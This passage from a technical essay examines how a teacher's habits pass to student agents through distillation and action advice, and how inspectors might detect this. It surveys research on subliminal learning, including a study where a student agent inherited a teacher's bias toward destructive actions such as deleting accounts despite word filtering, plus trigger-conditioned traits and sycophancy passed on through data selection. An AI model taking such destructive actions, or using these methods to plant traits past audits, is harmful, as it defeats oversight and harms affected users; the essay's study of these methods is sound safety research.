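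A further test set the output of one layer at a time to zero. One model's success rate fell from 88–99% to 0%, regardless of the layer. Another model's success rate on one set of tasks fell only from 74.8% to 71.0% on average. These results show how much each design depends on having all its layers, but not which layers hold knowledge from before fine-tuning. Finding that out would require a comparison with a network that never had a teacher.

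### Removing what the student copied

A test of uptake can combine removal with such a comparison. The inspector resets a copied part of the finished student, for example by giving it random weights, and measures how much the student's score on the target task falls. The inspector then resets the same part of a student trained from scratch. Let $J_S$ and $J_0$ be the scores of the copied student and the one trained from scratch, and let $J_S^{-c}$ and $J_0^{-c}$ be their scores after the inspector resets part $c$. The student's reliance on what it copied is roughly

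$$\big(J_S - J_S^{-c}\big) - \big(J_0 - J_0^{-c}\big)$$

The second bracket is necessary because some parts are vital in any network. Neither student can process the maze without its input layers, so a large fall after resetting them shows nothing about the teacher. The result can also be too low. Barez and colleagues point out that large networks often process the same information in several places, so another part may take over from the one the inspector resets.

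The locked-door world shows what the test could find. Suppose a student has learned the whole task after fine-tuning, and another has learned it from scratch with more training. In the teacher, the inspector has found a group of units that steer it towards a goal in view. With invented numbers, resetting these units in both students might give:

| Success rate | Copied student | After reset | Student from scratch | After reset |
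|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetches the key and opens the door | 95% | 93% | 95% | 92% |
| Reaches the goal when started beyond the door | 98% | 35% | 98% | 94% |

Beyond the door, the copied student loses 63 percentage points and the student trained from scratch loses 4, so the copied student's reliance on the copied units is 59 points. After training, it still steers with what it got from the teacher. It may have been able to learn to steer without the teacher, though, because the student trained from scratch steers just as well with other units.

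The copied steering skill may have helped the student learn to fetch the key by turning lucky door openings into rewards early in training, even though the first row would suggest that the teacher had nothing to do with the key. Once the student has learned to fetch the key, it no longer needs the steering units for that part of the task. To detect this earlier help, the inspector has to reset the units before fine-tuning and train the student again. If the new student rarely learns to fetch the key in the same number of training steps, the copied units helped the original student learn to fetch it, even though they don't control the fetching themselves.

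Campbell and colleagues' comparison of fine-tuning methods already includes a rough version of this second experiment. Starting the later layers from random weights instead of copying them raised the student's final reward by about 0.50.

An inspector could also check whether training erased the teacher's bad habit or only suppressed it. The finished student no longer walks to the locked door without the key, but a crosscoder might find a new feature that is active whenever the door is locked and the key is still on the floor. If switching this feature off makes the student head for the door again, the habit is still in the network and could return in a task where the feature stays inactive.

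## Inspecting distillation: traits that pass through harmless-looking data

An engineer who distils a policy can store each state the student trained on, with the teacher's action probabilities and the student's loss in that state. For a MiniGrid agent, that is seven probabilities per state, which anyone can read. A high loss shows where the student failed to copy the teacher, but a low loss is harder to interpret.

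Suppose the goal lies straight ahead through a doorway, and the teacher moves forward with probability 0.9. A student that has learned to head for the goal and one that has learned to head for the doorway can both match this probability exactly, giving a loss of zero. They behave differently only when the goal is somewhere else, and the record may contain no such state.

*Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes two language-model students that learned to favour answers their teachers scored highly. One came to behave much like its teacher and gained 16.2 percentage points in accuracy. The other put most of its probability on a few pathological kinds of answer that happened to score highly, and it never learned to reason as its teacher did.

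In these cases, the habit at least appeared in situations like those the student trained on. Language models can also pick up habits with no visible connection to their training data.

### Traits the data never mentions

In subliminal learning, a student model acquires a trait from teacher outputs that have nothing to do with that trait. Cloud and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025. In their main experiment, they instructed a language model to love owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the numbers, without the instruction, and the copy developed a preference for owls (described in Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*). When Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with wolves in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, the share of answers that mentioned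 wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% in one configuration.

A favourite animal is a simple trait that a one-line instruction can produce. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, tested more complicated ones, again with a teacher and student that started from the same model:

| Trait | What the student trained on | Before | After | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the outputs of a small random network (share of variance explained) | Word lists and answers to ordinary requests | almost no valid answers | 0.38 | 0.92 |
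| Counting letters | Answers to ordinary requests | 27.3% | 59.8% | 95.2% |
| Answering in French if the prompt contains a female name | Number sequences | not given | 23.5% | 95.5% |
| Trying to cheat at chess | Number sequences | 10.9% | 58.3% | nearly 100% |

The first student learned part of a skill that it had completely lacked. The best linear formula explains 27% of the variance, so the student had also learned something about the network's nonlinear responses. The third student never answered in French when the name was male or absent, although its training data contained neither names nor French.

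Most of these students learned from the teacher's probabilities for the 32 likeliest next tokens, as in policy distillation. When Dubiński and colleagues used only the tokens the teacher had written, the student of the random network learned the format of the answers, but its answers explained none of the variance. The French habit still transferred, but it took 4.5 million number sequences instead of 90,000 and peaked at 17.0%. Probabilities therefore seem to carry more of a hidden trait than chosen actions do, which also matters for action advice.

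The effect is most reliable when teacher and student start from the same model. A student from a different model family scored 9.8% at counting letters before training on the teacher's answers and 9.5% after, although direct training raised its score to 80.9%. However, traits have passed between different models when the teacher's answers covered a broad range of subjects, according to work cited in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026).

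### Explanations of the transfer

One explanation is that copying any of the teacher's outputs pulls the student's weights towards the teacher's. Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, works this out for a small network. Suppose both start from the same weights and the teacher's training changes them by $\Delta\theta_T$. If the student now learns to match some of the teacher's outputs under a squared-error loss, its first update is approximately

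$$d_0 \approx \mathbb{E}_x\big[J^\top J\big]\,\Delta\theta_T$$

where $J$ measures how those outputs respond to each weight on input $x$. The overlap between this update and the teacher's own change is then

$$\Delta\theta_T \cdot d_0 \approx \mathbb{E}_x\big[\|J\,\Delta\theta_T\|^2\big] \ge 0$$

A squared length can't be negative, so whatever the inputs are, a small step moves the student either towards the teacher or at right angles to that direction. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem of this kind. It requires the student and teacher to share a starting point, and it doesn't determine how much of a particular trait the student picks up.

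The plainest example of the effect is an experiment with handwritten digits. The network has ten outputs for the digits and several spare ones that the teacher's training ignores. A student with the same random starting weights as the teacher learns only to match the teacher's spare outputs on images of noise. It then classifies digits well above chance, although it has never trained on one. Madl measured the angle between $d_0$ and $\Delta\theta_T$ before training any students, and the angle predicted how much each student would learn, with a rank correlation of about 0.95. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) attributes the transfer in the same experiment to alignment that lasts over many updates.

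For large language models, Blank and colleagues propose a more specific mechanism. An instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's activations by a nearly constant amount, called a steering vector. This shift slightly changes which numbers the teacher writes, and a student trained on those numbers learns a similar shift. When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher while it was writing, the student acquired almost none of the trait. For four of the 16 animals they tested, adding the vector to the original model didn't make it name the animal, and those four preferences didn't transfer either. On this account, a shared model matters because the vector's side effects on numbers differ from one model to another.

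A single vector doesn't explain everything the student learns. Dubiński and colleagues trained the best vector they could find for predicting the random network, and on ordinary inputs it did as well as the subliminal student (0.39 against 0.38). When they added one half to every input, the vector's score fell to 0.11, while the student's fell only to 0.29. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) likewise finds that students imitate their teachers at the level of individual activations, which is finer than broad meaning.

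Other researchers have looked for the signal in particular tokens. Zur and colleagues suggested that some tokens are entangled, so making a certain number more likely also makes a certain animal more likely. But Schrodi and colleagues found that the effect persisted when they excluded entangled tokens from the training data. They traced it to the few positions where teachers with different traits would produce different tokens, and hiding those positions from the student eliminated the effect.

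Madl argues that how a trait passes from teacher to student depends on the trait. A preference for a named company or product can pass through words whose output weights are similar to the name's. When the name itself was hidden from training, the student's probability of producing it still rose to 0.40 on average, but separating the name's output weights from those of these words nearly stopped the transfer. A tendency to agree with the user passed mainly through the rest of the network, and none of the four checks Madl tried caught it.

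### Why the effect is brittle

Nief and colleagues found that preferences passed from teacher to student only under certain training settings. When they trained students with LoRA, the effect was weak if the added modules were very small and strongest at an intermediate size that differed between animals. It was absent when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the instructions at the start of the prompt. The student that mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers did so in only 12.9% when the researchers left out the standard opening instructions used in its training.

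Blank and colleagues also found no transfer in any of three models when they trained all the weights. They found none with plain gradient descent either, although these students reached about the same training loss as students that did acquire the trait. An inspector could not have distinguished the two groups by their loss alone.

A single test at the end of training can also miss a trait that was present earlier. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) tracked student models throughout training and saw preferences spike and then reverse.

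A student's training data may carry a trait even if the student doesn't show it. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, two Llama models acquired almost none of the teacher's preferences under the usual procedure. Both began to pick them up when the researchers added 16 meaningless tokens to the opening instructions, or trained only the part of the network that first represents each token. The digit experiment needs no added modules and, according to Cloud and colleagues, works even with a single step of plain gradient descent. The restrictions found in language models may therefore not hold for small networks.

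### An agent that learned to delete

In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) tested whether an agent can pass on a dangerous habit in this way. They trained a Llama model with 8 billion weights on 150 tasks in which deleting something was the right response, such as dealing with an account that posts spam. This teacher then wrote 400 short plans for safe tasks, such as reading files and generating reports. A filter discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or matched any of 25 word patterns, including forms of "delete", "clean" and "drop". They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining plans.

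The test consisted of 100 ambiguous tasks, such as handling an account with unusual login activity. The agent could delete the account, suspend it or flag it for review. In the first version, the agent only wrote a plan. In the second, its tool calls took effect, and it had up to eight turns, so it could look things up before acting.

Two controls separate the habit from the general effects of distillation. The teacher for the format-matched control trained on the same 150 tasks, with each destructive tool replaced by a reversible one. The teacher for the random control trained on assorted harmless tasks.

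| Agent | Destructive action first, plan only | Destructive action first, calls executed | Episodes ending in destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.2% | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Student, random control | 16.4% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Student, format-matched control | 6.9% | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of the biased teacher | 35.5% | 24.9% | 33.9% |

In the first version, the control students became somewhat more destructive, although their teachers had no bias towards deletion. Dang and colleagues attribute this to the style of the plans. All the fine-tuned teachers wrote short plans that went straight to an action, and a student that acts immediately will sometimes choose deletion. The best evidence that the habit itself passed from teacher to student comes from the version in which students could investigate first. There, the controls chose a destructive action about as rarely as the original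 model, while the biased teacher's student stayed 20 percentage points above the format-matched control.

The three students averaged 35.5% but varied widely, choosing a destructive action first in 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8% of trials. Each came from a separate training run, and three runs are too few to predict the result of a fourth. The effect also appeared in larger Qwen models, at 33.1% compared with 3.8% with 14 billion weights, and 22.8% compared with 6.6% with 32 billion.

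Transfer to another model family was weaker. When the Llama teacher's plans trained a Qwen model with 7 billion weights, destructive first choices rose from 16.2% to 25.5% on average, but one of the three students ended at 3.6%, well below where it started. In a smaller test with shell commands, run once over 20 tasks, a preference for one command over its alternatives transferred strongly between the same two families, rising from 0% to 45%. On TerminalBench, a more realistic set of shell tasks, the student of a teacher biased towards unsafe file permissions set them first in only 2 of 26 tasks, which Dang and colleagues say they can't distinguish from noise.

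The measured effect depends on the options the test offers. With a single harmless alternative to deletion, the original model was already destructive in 77.2% of trials and the student in 82.7%. With five alternatives, the figures were 9.2% and 49.9%. The students mostly obeyed explicit prohibitions, making destructive choices 0–3% of the time in nearly every such test.

Dang and colleagues trained a teacher to be destructive only after a trigger phrase. It was destructive at rates between 18.4% and 64.4% with the phrase and between 6.0% and 11.6% without it, but its students behaved no differently with the phrase than without it. The teacher had been destructive in only half of its training examples, so its bias may have been too weak to pass on. Dubiński and colleagues did pass on a conditional trait, the French habit, but they used far more data, trained the student to match the teacher's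 probabilities, and kept only the half of the examples most typical of the teacher.

### What a filter can leave in the data

Dang and colleagues next had a language model look for any hint of destruction in the plans. It caught all five destructive test plans that contained none of the filtered words, and it passed all three harmless ones. It removed one of the experiment's 1,200 trajectories, a call to a record-purging tool that the word filter had missed. Transfer did not fall after the removal, averaging 41.8% compared with 35.5% before, and the student whose data had lost that plan went from 8.8% to 27.8%. That 19-point jump is probably due more to unstable training than to the loss of one harmful example.

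The researchers then looked for what carried the habit. The teacher had a distinctive style, writing plans of about 9 to 14 words where the original model wrote about 65, but the control teachers wrote in the same style. In the filtered data, the biased teacher chose less drastic tools than the format-matched teacher did, so a student that copied those choices should have become more cautious.

The filter itself may also have passed on the bias. It discarded 84%, 39% and 68% of the biased teacher's plans in the three runs, but almost none of the control teachers' plans. Some safe tasks disappeared entirely, leaving 22, 52 and 38 of the original 60 prompts. The teacher's bias therefore determined which tasks the student practised. An auditor could approve every remaining plan without noticing this, because the evidence would be in the missing plans. Campbell and colleagues propose examining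 readable state-action pairs, and that inspection could miss the same kind of evidence.

Among the three students, destructiveness rose as the number of surviving plans fell. That fits the explanation, but a strongly biased teacher would produce the same pattern, because it would lose more plans to the filter and have more bias to pass on. The relation was negative in eight of ten conditions, which could be chance. In the two larger models, the filter kept most of the data and the student still picked up the habit, so heavy filtering can't be necessary for the transfer.

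Separate work shows that selecting training data can by itself transfer a trait. Hu and colleagues used a method by Aden-Ali and colleagues that scores existing pairs of better and worse answers. The score is how much an instruction, such as one to agree with everything the user says, would increase a model's preference for the better answer. They kept the 25,000 highest-scoring pairs out of 740,000. No biased model had written any of these pairs, yet training on them made five models more sycophantic, including four unrelated to the one that did the scoring. Dang and colleagues' filter was much cruder and was not designed to have this effect, so Hu and colleagues' result shows only that transfer through selection is possible.

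### Finding and reducing an unknown trait

Testing a student only for the suspected trait can miss larger changes. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) measured how training changed the student's probability of giving each of 30 possible answers, across 900 combinations of teacher and experimental condition. In 75.3% of these combinations, some other answer gained more than the teacher's own trait. For example, a teacher that preferred emerald could raise the student's preference for green more than for emerald.

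Hu and colleagues look for the trait in the data before anyone trains a student. If an instruction $s^*$ produced the data, the average loss of the original model under any other instruction $s$ is

$$\mathcal{L}(s) = \text{constant} + \mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\cdot|x,s^*)\,\|\,p(\cdot|x,s)\big)\big]$$

which is lowest when $s$ is the original instruction. Their method, SALVE, first finds a list of numbers that works like a good instruction, then asks the model to put it into words and keeps the wording that best fits the data. It named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. It also worked on data from which the student had learned nothing, but it was much less reliable when the teacher's bias came from a steering vector instead of an instruction.

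Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, search the student's weights. They have one teacher generate data for several unrelated tasks, fine-tune a copy of the same model on each, and record the weight changes. The teacher's trait should appear in all of them to about the same degree, while useful skills vary from task to task. Their estimate of the trait's direction is

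$$\hat{u} \propto S^{-1}\bar\Delta$$

where $\bar\Delta$ is the average weight change and $S$ measures how the changes vary and covary between tasks. Suppose three tasks change the weights by 1.1, 0.8 and 1.1 along one direction and by 1, 5 and 9 along another. The second average is five times as large, but dividing each average by its variance gives 50 for the first direction and 0.47 for the second. Pushing the model far along the estimated direction made it mention the teacher's favourite animal in answers to unrelated questions, which tells an inspector what to look for. Removing a suitable amount of the direction suppressed the preference with almost no loss of performance on the tasks.

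The method always returns some direction, even when there is no hidden trait. It also assumes that a hidden trait appears consistently across tasks, so it might miss one that depends on a trigger. Egan and colleagues tested it only on animal preferences in one model with small added modules.

Yanagisawa and colleagues try to prevent the transfer with a penalty like those that protect old skills in fine-tuning. They penalise the KL divergence from the original model, at full strength for the first third of training and then less and less. With teachers that solved mathematics problems, this cut the average rise in the probability of the teacher's animal from 3.32 to 0.85 percentage points, while the gain in mathematics fell only from 23.0 to 22.2 points. The results varied between models. In Gemma the animal's probability still rose by 4.14 points, and Llama lost 7.3 points of its gain in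 mathematics. A penalty late in training worked less well than an early one, and rewording the prompts or freezing some layers gave less consistent results.

### Small agents that also learn from reward

None of these experiments involved a student that learned from reward during distillation, as kickstarted agents do. Reward should remove some inherited habits. *I-SDPO* (2026) gives a simple model of what happens near the best policy for the reward, with weights $\theta^*$. If the distillation loss is lowest at $\theta^* + b$ instead, and both losses curve in the same way, a student that minimises the reward loss plus $\lambda$ times the distillation loss ends at

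$$\theta = \theta^* + \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\,b$$

With $\lambda = 1$, half of the teacher's error remains however long the student trains, but the error disappears if $\lambda$ fades to zero. However, the model assumes that reward corrects errors in every direction. If two routes round a wall are equally short, reward won't remove an inherited preference for the left one. It also won't correct habits in states that never arise in the target task, and those habits would matter if someone later moved the agent to a third task.

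The starting weights probably matter more. In many game experiments on policy distillation, the student starts from fresh random weights or uses a different network from its teacher, so the argument from shared weights gives no reason to expect subliminal learning. A student that starts from an earlier copy of its teacher is more at risk of it. The digit experiment met this condition in a small network that trained without added modules, so the failure of full fine-tuning to pass on traits in language models is little reassurance. However, the student in the digit experiment never learned from reward, and it produced labels instead of moves that affect what happens next.

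Small agents take little compute to train, so an engineer could directly test whether shared starting weights help pass on a teacher's habits. The engineer could distil the same stored states and probabilities into several students that share the teacher's starting weights and several that don't, then run them all in states missing from the record. If one of the teacher's habits appeared consistently in the first group but not in the second, the shared weights would be the likely cause.

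## What a log of advice shows and what it leaves out

Of the three methods, action advice leaves the easiest record to read. An engineer can store every state in which the teacher advised the student and the action it suggested. Campbell and colleagues argue that an outside observer can learn exactly what the teacher passed on just by reading these pairs. With kickstarting, they say, the observer would have to interpret a loss in each state, and with reward shaping, the observer would have to try several actions and compare the bonuses.

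In kickstarting, the teacher's probabilities are just as easy to store and read as advice. The advantage of advice is that the student carries out every suggestion, so the log can also include what happened next.

### Two illustrated episodes

Campbell and colleagues support their claim with two short episodes. The first shows five moments in the locked-door world. In the first three, the teacher suggests moving towards the door while the key is still on the floor. The introspective test blocks these suggestions, and the student collects the key by its own choice. In the last two, the student has reached the bottom rooms and the test lets the advice through. At one of these moments, the student is about to move the wrong way, and the advice sends it towards the goal.

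The second episode comes from Carnival, a shooting game, with the teacher trained on Air Raid. The teacher suggests firing, but the test blocks the suggestion. At the next moment the teacher suggests firing again, and the student follows. The teacher then suggests movements that line up more shots, and one suggestion leads the student to destroy a valuable target in the furthest row, worth 60 points.

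A log of states and actions doesn't show why the test blocked the first shot and allowed the second. That depended on the two value estimates that the test compares. An engineer could log these too, but the log would show only that they differed, not what on the screen made them differ.

The researchers picked out these two episodes and did not test whether people could find a bad habit by reading a log. A full log is also long. With the gridworld settings, a teacher whose advice always passed the test would give about 99,000 suggestions in a run of 500,000 steps. With the Atari settings, it would give about a million. Reading one suggestion per second without a break would take 28 hours for the gridworld and more than 11 days for Atari. Campbell and colleagues' map of where the teacher gave advice in the gridworld is a practical summary, but it leaves out the actions.

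### Advice that comes with a reason

Guo and colleagues' method, Explainable Action Advising, attaches a reason to each suggestion. It starts by copying the teacher's network into a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no checks on features of the state. Each path through the tree ends in a leaf, which names an action.

They build the tree with VIPER, a procedure that Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, designed to make policies easier to verify. It works as follows:

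1. Let the teacher play, and record each state with the teacher's action.
2. Draw a sample of these records in which states where a mistake would be costly appear more often.
3. Train a decision tree on the sample.
4. Let the tree play, record what the teacher would have done in each state the tree reaches, add this to the records and return to step 2.
5. After a fixed number of rounds, keep the tree that does best in tests.

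The fourth step adds states that the teacher never visits itself. In the second step, the chance of drawing a state is proportional to

$$\tilde\ell(s) = V_T(s) - \min_a Q_T(s,a)$$

If the teacher always takes its best action, this weight is the gap between the values of the best and worst actions, which Torrey and Taylor called importance. For example, three actions might be worth 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78 in an empty corridor, and 0.80, 0.70 and 0 next to a ghost. The weights are then 0.02 and 0.80, so the state next to the ghost is 40 times as likely to enter the sample. For teachers that output probabilities, Bastani and colleagues use $\log \pi_T(a|s)$ in place of the Q-values.

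The weighting makes the trees much smaller. On a version of Pong that supplies positions and speeds instead of pixels, VIPER needed a tree of 769 nodes (checks and leaves) for a perfect score, while an older procedure that weights all mistakes equally needed 7,967.

The teacher sends a leaf's action as advice, along with the path of checks that leads to it. In a rescue task, for example, the path might be "there is a victim in this room, and no rubble covers the victim, so heal". The student keeps its own partial copy of the tree and adds any part of the path that the copy lacks. If the copy later leads to an action in a new state, the student can reuse the advice without asking the teacher, though it does so less often as training goes on.

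The path also lets the student refuse advice from a different task. The student rejects a suggestion and follows its own policy if the path depends on a feature that exists only in the source task, or if the current state contains a feature that exists only in the target task.

### Pac-Man, football and rescue

Guo and colleagues first tested the method with teachers trained on the student's own task. In Pac-Man, 10 suggestions over 10,000 episodes produced a large improvement over ordinary advice. Every game started from the same position, so the student could reuse each suggestion many times. In a football game with two attackers and two defenders, 300 suggestions with reasons did only slightly better than 300 without.

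In the rescue task, an engineer clears rubble, a medic heals the victims underneath, and the team earns 10 points per victim. In a building with 14 rooms and two victims, the teachers averaged 10 points, half the maximum. Guo and colleagues report that their students reached optimal performance there, based on only three runs.

The transfer test used a building with four rooms and one victim. The teachers had trained without rubble and had not learned to clear it, but the students faced rubble in every room. Students that received advice reached the best possible reward within 10,000 episodes under each of four rules for timing the advice, over five runs. Students trained from scratch and students that started from the teachers' weights did not reach it consistently. The result was nearly as good when the teachers had only their trees, without their original networks.

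In another test, students that had learned from advice in the building without rubble moved to the one with rubble, where they had no teacher. Some ignored the parts of their trees that didn't apply there and explored instead. They earned higher rewards at the start than students that used their whole trees, and they also learned faster under three of the four timing rules.

The main transfer test didn't include advice without reasons, so it doesn't show how much the reasons added. The task also suits the rejection rule unusually well, because the only change is a named feature. In the locked-door world, the rule would block the teacher's advice whenever the state included a key or a door. That helps before the student goes through the door, but afterwards the rule would also block good advice if the state description still included the open door.

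The rule can't detect a feature that exists in both tasks but no longer indicates the right move in the new one. In CoinRun, for example, both tasks have a coin and an end of the level. A person reading the tree might be suspicious if it never checked where the coin was, but the tree could check the coin's position even if the network had learned to run to the end. The coin was always at the end during training, so checking for either one would fit the teacher's moves equally well.

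### How closely a tree matches its network

Guo and colleagues' teacher takes its suggestions from the tree, so the path through it is the true reason for each suggestion. The original network may choose the same action for a different reason. This can happen even with the optional check, which limits advice to states where the tree and the network agree on the action.

Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, counts 17 works that copy an agent's policy into a decision tree, more than for any other readable form. The usual measure of quality is agreement, the share of states in which the tree and the agent choose the same action. Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, used a tree with 100 leaves to copy an agent that switches connections in a power grid. The tree's choice matched the agent's in 78.3%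 of test states and was among the agent's top three in 99.9%.

Agreement is a poor guide to how well the copy plays. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) and Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, compared several Atari agents and a simulated moon lander with readable copies. Some copies were trees and others were logistic regressions, which compute a weighted sum of features for each action:

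| Agent | Readable copy | Agreement | Copy's score compared with the agent's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, PPO | Logistic regression | 82.9% | much lower |
| Road Runner, DQN | Tree | 54.7% | slightly higher |
| Lunar Lander, DQN | Tree | 78.0% | 45.6% |
| Lunar Lander, DQN | Logistic regression | 73.0% | 198.4% |

The first two rows come from the 2025 study and the last two from Qian and colleagues. Bastani and colleagues constructed an example that shows how this can happen. The teacher walks left along a corridor and turns off just before the end to collect a large reward. A slightly smaller reward lies at the far right. A policy that always goes left agrees with the teacher in every state but one and earns nothing, while one that always goes right earns nearly as much as the teacher despite disagreeing almost everywhere.

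A decision tree can agree perfectly with an agent's recorded actions and still be uninformative. Qian and colleagues recorded 173,506 states from a Ms. Pac-Man agent trained with A2C, an actor-critic algorithm. The agent had taken the same action in every state, so the tree shrank to a single leaf. The same happened with 278,159 states from a Road Runner agent. These trees correctly show what the agents did, but not what their networks would do in other states. If such an agent became a teacher, each suggestion would come with a tree path that contained no conditions.

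Two policies can also succeed in different ways. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026), a tree distilled from a network kept a pole balanced for all 1,000 steps in all 50 episodes. But the network pushed the cart smoothly, while the tree switched rapidly between strong pushes in opposite directions.

A tree can have faults that the network it was copied from lacks. Bastani and colleagues copied a network that played a simplified Pong perfectly into a tree with 31 nodes. The tree also scored perfectly in tests, but a program that checks logical formulas found a starting position from which it would lose. When the ball was near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. The network didn't make this mistake, although Bastani and colleagues couldn't rule out that it made others. They added one check to the tree and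 proved that the repaired tree never loses, but the proof doesn't cover the network.

Large trees are also hard to inspect. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) describes the most frequent checks in its trees as an "interpretable audit trail", but each tree has about 1,800 checks at a depth of 15 and 4,200 at a depth of 20. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that people can't work through deep trees by hand, even though a computer can always list the rules behind an action. Sending one path at a time helps, because a path through a tree of depth 15 has at most 15 checks.

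The reader also has to understand what each check in a tree measures. Qian and colleagues' Atari trees use 16 unnamed numbers from an image-processing network, so a typical check is whether feature 13 is at most 0.81. The researchers asked 50 people to work out which action a tree would choose in four states. This tests whether people can follow a tree, which is much easier than finding out what an agent learned from its teacher. The published trees are cut off after three levels to make them legible, but the reported scores are for the full trees.

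### From what the teacher sent to what the student learned

If the student follows every suggestion and receives nothing else from the teacher, a complete log of advice shows everything the teacher sent. This part of Campbell and colleagues' claim is sound and useful. For example, an inspector could search the log for every suggestion to walk to a locked door.

You can't tell from the log alone what the student learns from a suggestion, because the student's network uses the same weights in other states. In the apple-fetching example, training on the way out damaged or improved the student's moves on the way back, depending on how similar the two observations were. A list of the moves on the way out would be the same in both cases.

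Suggestions that look identical in a log can also change the student by different amounts. Campbell and colleagues use importance ratios, which give an advised move less weight if the student was unlikely to choose it. If the teacher's probability for a move is 0.8, the weight is 0.5 for a student that gave the move a probability of 0.4, and 0.025 for one that gave it 0.02. The advice directly changes the policy much less in the second case, although the student makes the move in both. An inspector would need the teacher's and the student's probabilities to see this.

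The teacher also influences what the student learns by choosing the states in which it gives advice. Suppose two equally long routes lead round a wall, and the teacher gives correct advice but only on the left one. The student might at first reach the goal 90% of the time on the left route and 10% of the time on the right. The critic will then value the left route more, and the actor will learn to prefer it. An inspector who checked each suggestion would find no mistakes and no advice to choose left over right.

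Language-model research gives some reason to take this seriously. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, the source of the selection method that Hu and colleagues used to make models sycophantic, points out that datasets can carry signals that no single example reveals. The filter in Dang and colleagues' experiment on agents may have passed on a bias in the same way. In both cases, the signal would be in the pattern of what the data includes and leaves out.

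A better log would therefore also record the states where the teacher gave no advice, and why. An inspector could then compare how often the student received help on each route. In the example above, this would reveal the imbalance, which is not visible in the individual suggestions.

### What reward can correct

An advised student also learns from reward, so training makes a suggested move less likely if it turns out badly. This is the best reply to these worries, but it holds only if the student acts on its own often enough to discover something better. That is probably why fading advice worked in the locked-door world and constant advice did not.

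Training on reward corrects only habits that lower the reward, so the preference for the left route could survive even after the student had learned to use both routes equally well. A more practical case is Carnival, where Campbell and colleagues trained with rewards of only −1, 0 or 1, so the 60-point target in their example counted the same as any other. If a student picked up a teacher's habit of shooting at low-scoring targets, this reward would do little to correct it as long as the student hit targets equally often.

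Distillation can pass on hidden traits, but it is not known whether advice can. Dubiński and colleagues studied distillation, as did Dang and colleagues, and there seems to be no published test with action advice. The effect is probably weaker under advice, because the student receives chosen actions instead of probabilities, often starts from different weights, and learns from the results of its moves. But 99,000 choices among seven actions could easily contain a pattern that no reader would notice, and training on reward would not remove a trait that does not lower the reward.

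### Deleting one kind of advice

Dang and colleagues recommend that auditors test the behaviour of both teacher and student in ambiguous situations instead of relying on the training data. Such a test can show that the student has a habit, but not that the habit came from the teacher's advice. To check whether it did, an inspector can train new students without one kind of advice and compare their behaviour.

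In the locked-door world, the inspector might ask how much the advice given beyond the door contributed. This takes three groups of students:

- The first group receives all the advice.
- The second group receives no advice beyond the door, and the student chooses its own moves there.
- The third group receives advice everywhere, but the teacher withholds suggestions at random until it has withheld as many as in the second group.

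The third group is necessary because the second receives less advice overall, which could slow its learning no matter where the missing suggestions came from. If the advice budget is fixed, the teacher must not replace the missing suggestions with extra advice elsewhere. With Guo and colleagues' method, the student must also not store the deleted paths, or it could reuse them later.

Advice changes which states the student reaches, and so what advice it receives later. The inspector therefore can't test the effect of some advice by deleting it from an old log and training on the rest. The students trained with that advice and those trained without it each have to go through the whole of training.

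After training, the inspector turns off the advice and tests each behaviour separately. The results might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Advice during training | Fetches the key and opens the door | Reaches the goal when started beyond the door |
|---|---|---|
| All | 90% | 97% |
| None beyond the door | 35% | 88% |
| Same number withheld at random | 82% | 96% |

Removing the advice beyond the door lowers the rate of fetching the key by 55 percentage points, while removing the same amount at random lowers it by 8 points. About 47 of the 55 points therefore depend on where the advice was, although none of the deleted suggestions mentioned the key.

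The same method can test whether the choice of states for advice created a preference. The inspector trains one group with advice only on the left route and another with advice only on the right. If the preferred route changes with the advised route, the location of the advice caused the preference.

The main difficulty is noise. The results of the three students in Dang and colleagues' main experiment had a standard deviation of about 26 percentage points. If gridworld students varied as much, a comparison between two groups of ten would have a standard error of about 11 points. An effect of 47 points would be easy to detect, but detecting one of 10 points reliably would take about 100 runs per group.

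Three groups of ten runs in the gridworld would take 15 million steps, only 1.5 times as many as one of Campbell and colleagues' Atari runs. The same design in Atari would take 300 million steps per game. The number of runs needed also grows with the number of kinds of advice, because one kind can make up for the loss of another. If advice near the door and advice near the goal were each enough to teach the student the route, deleting only one would change nothing, so the inspector would have to delete both to see an effect. Testing every combination of five kinds of advice would take 32 groups of ten runs, or 320 runs.
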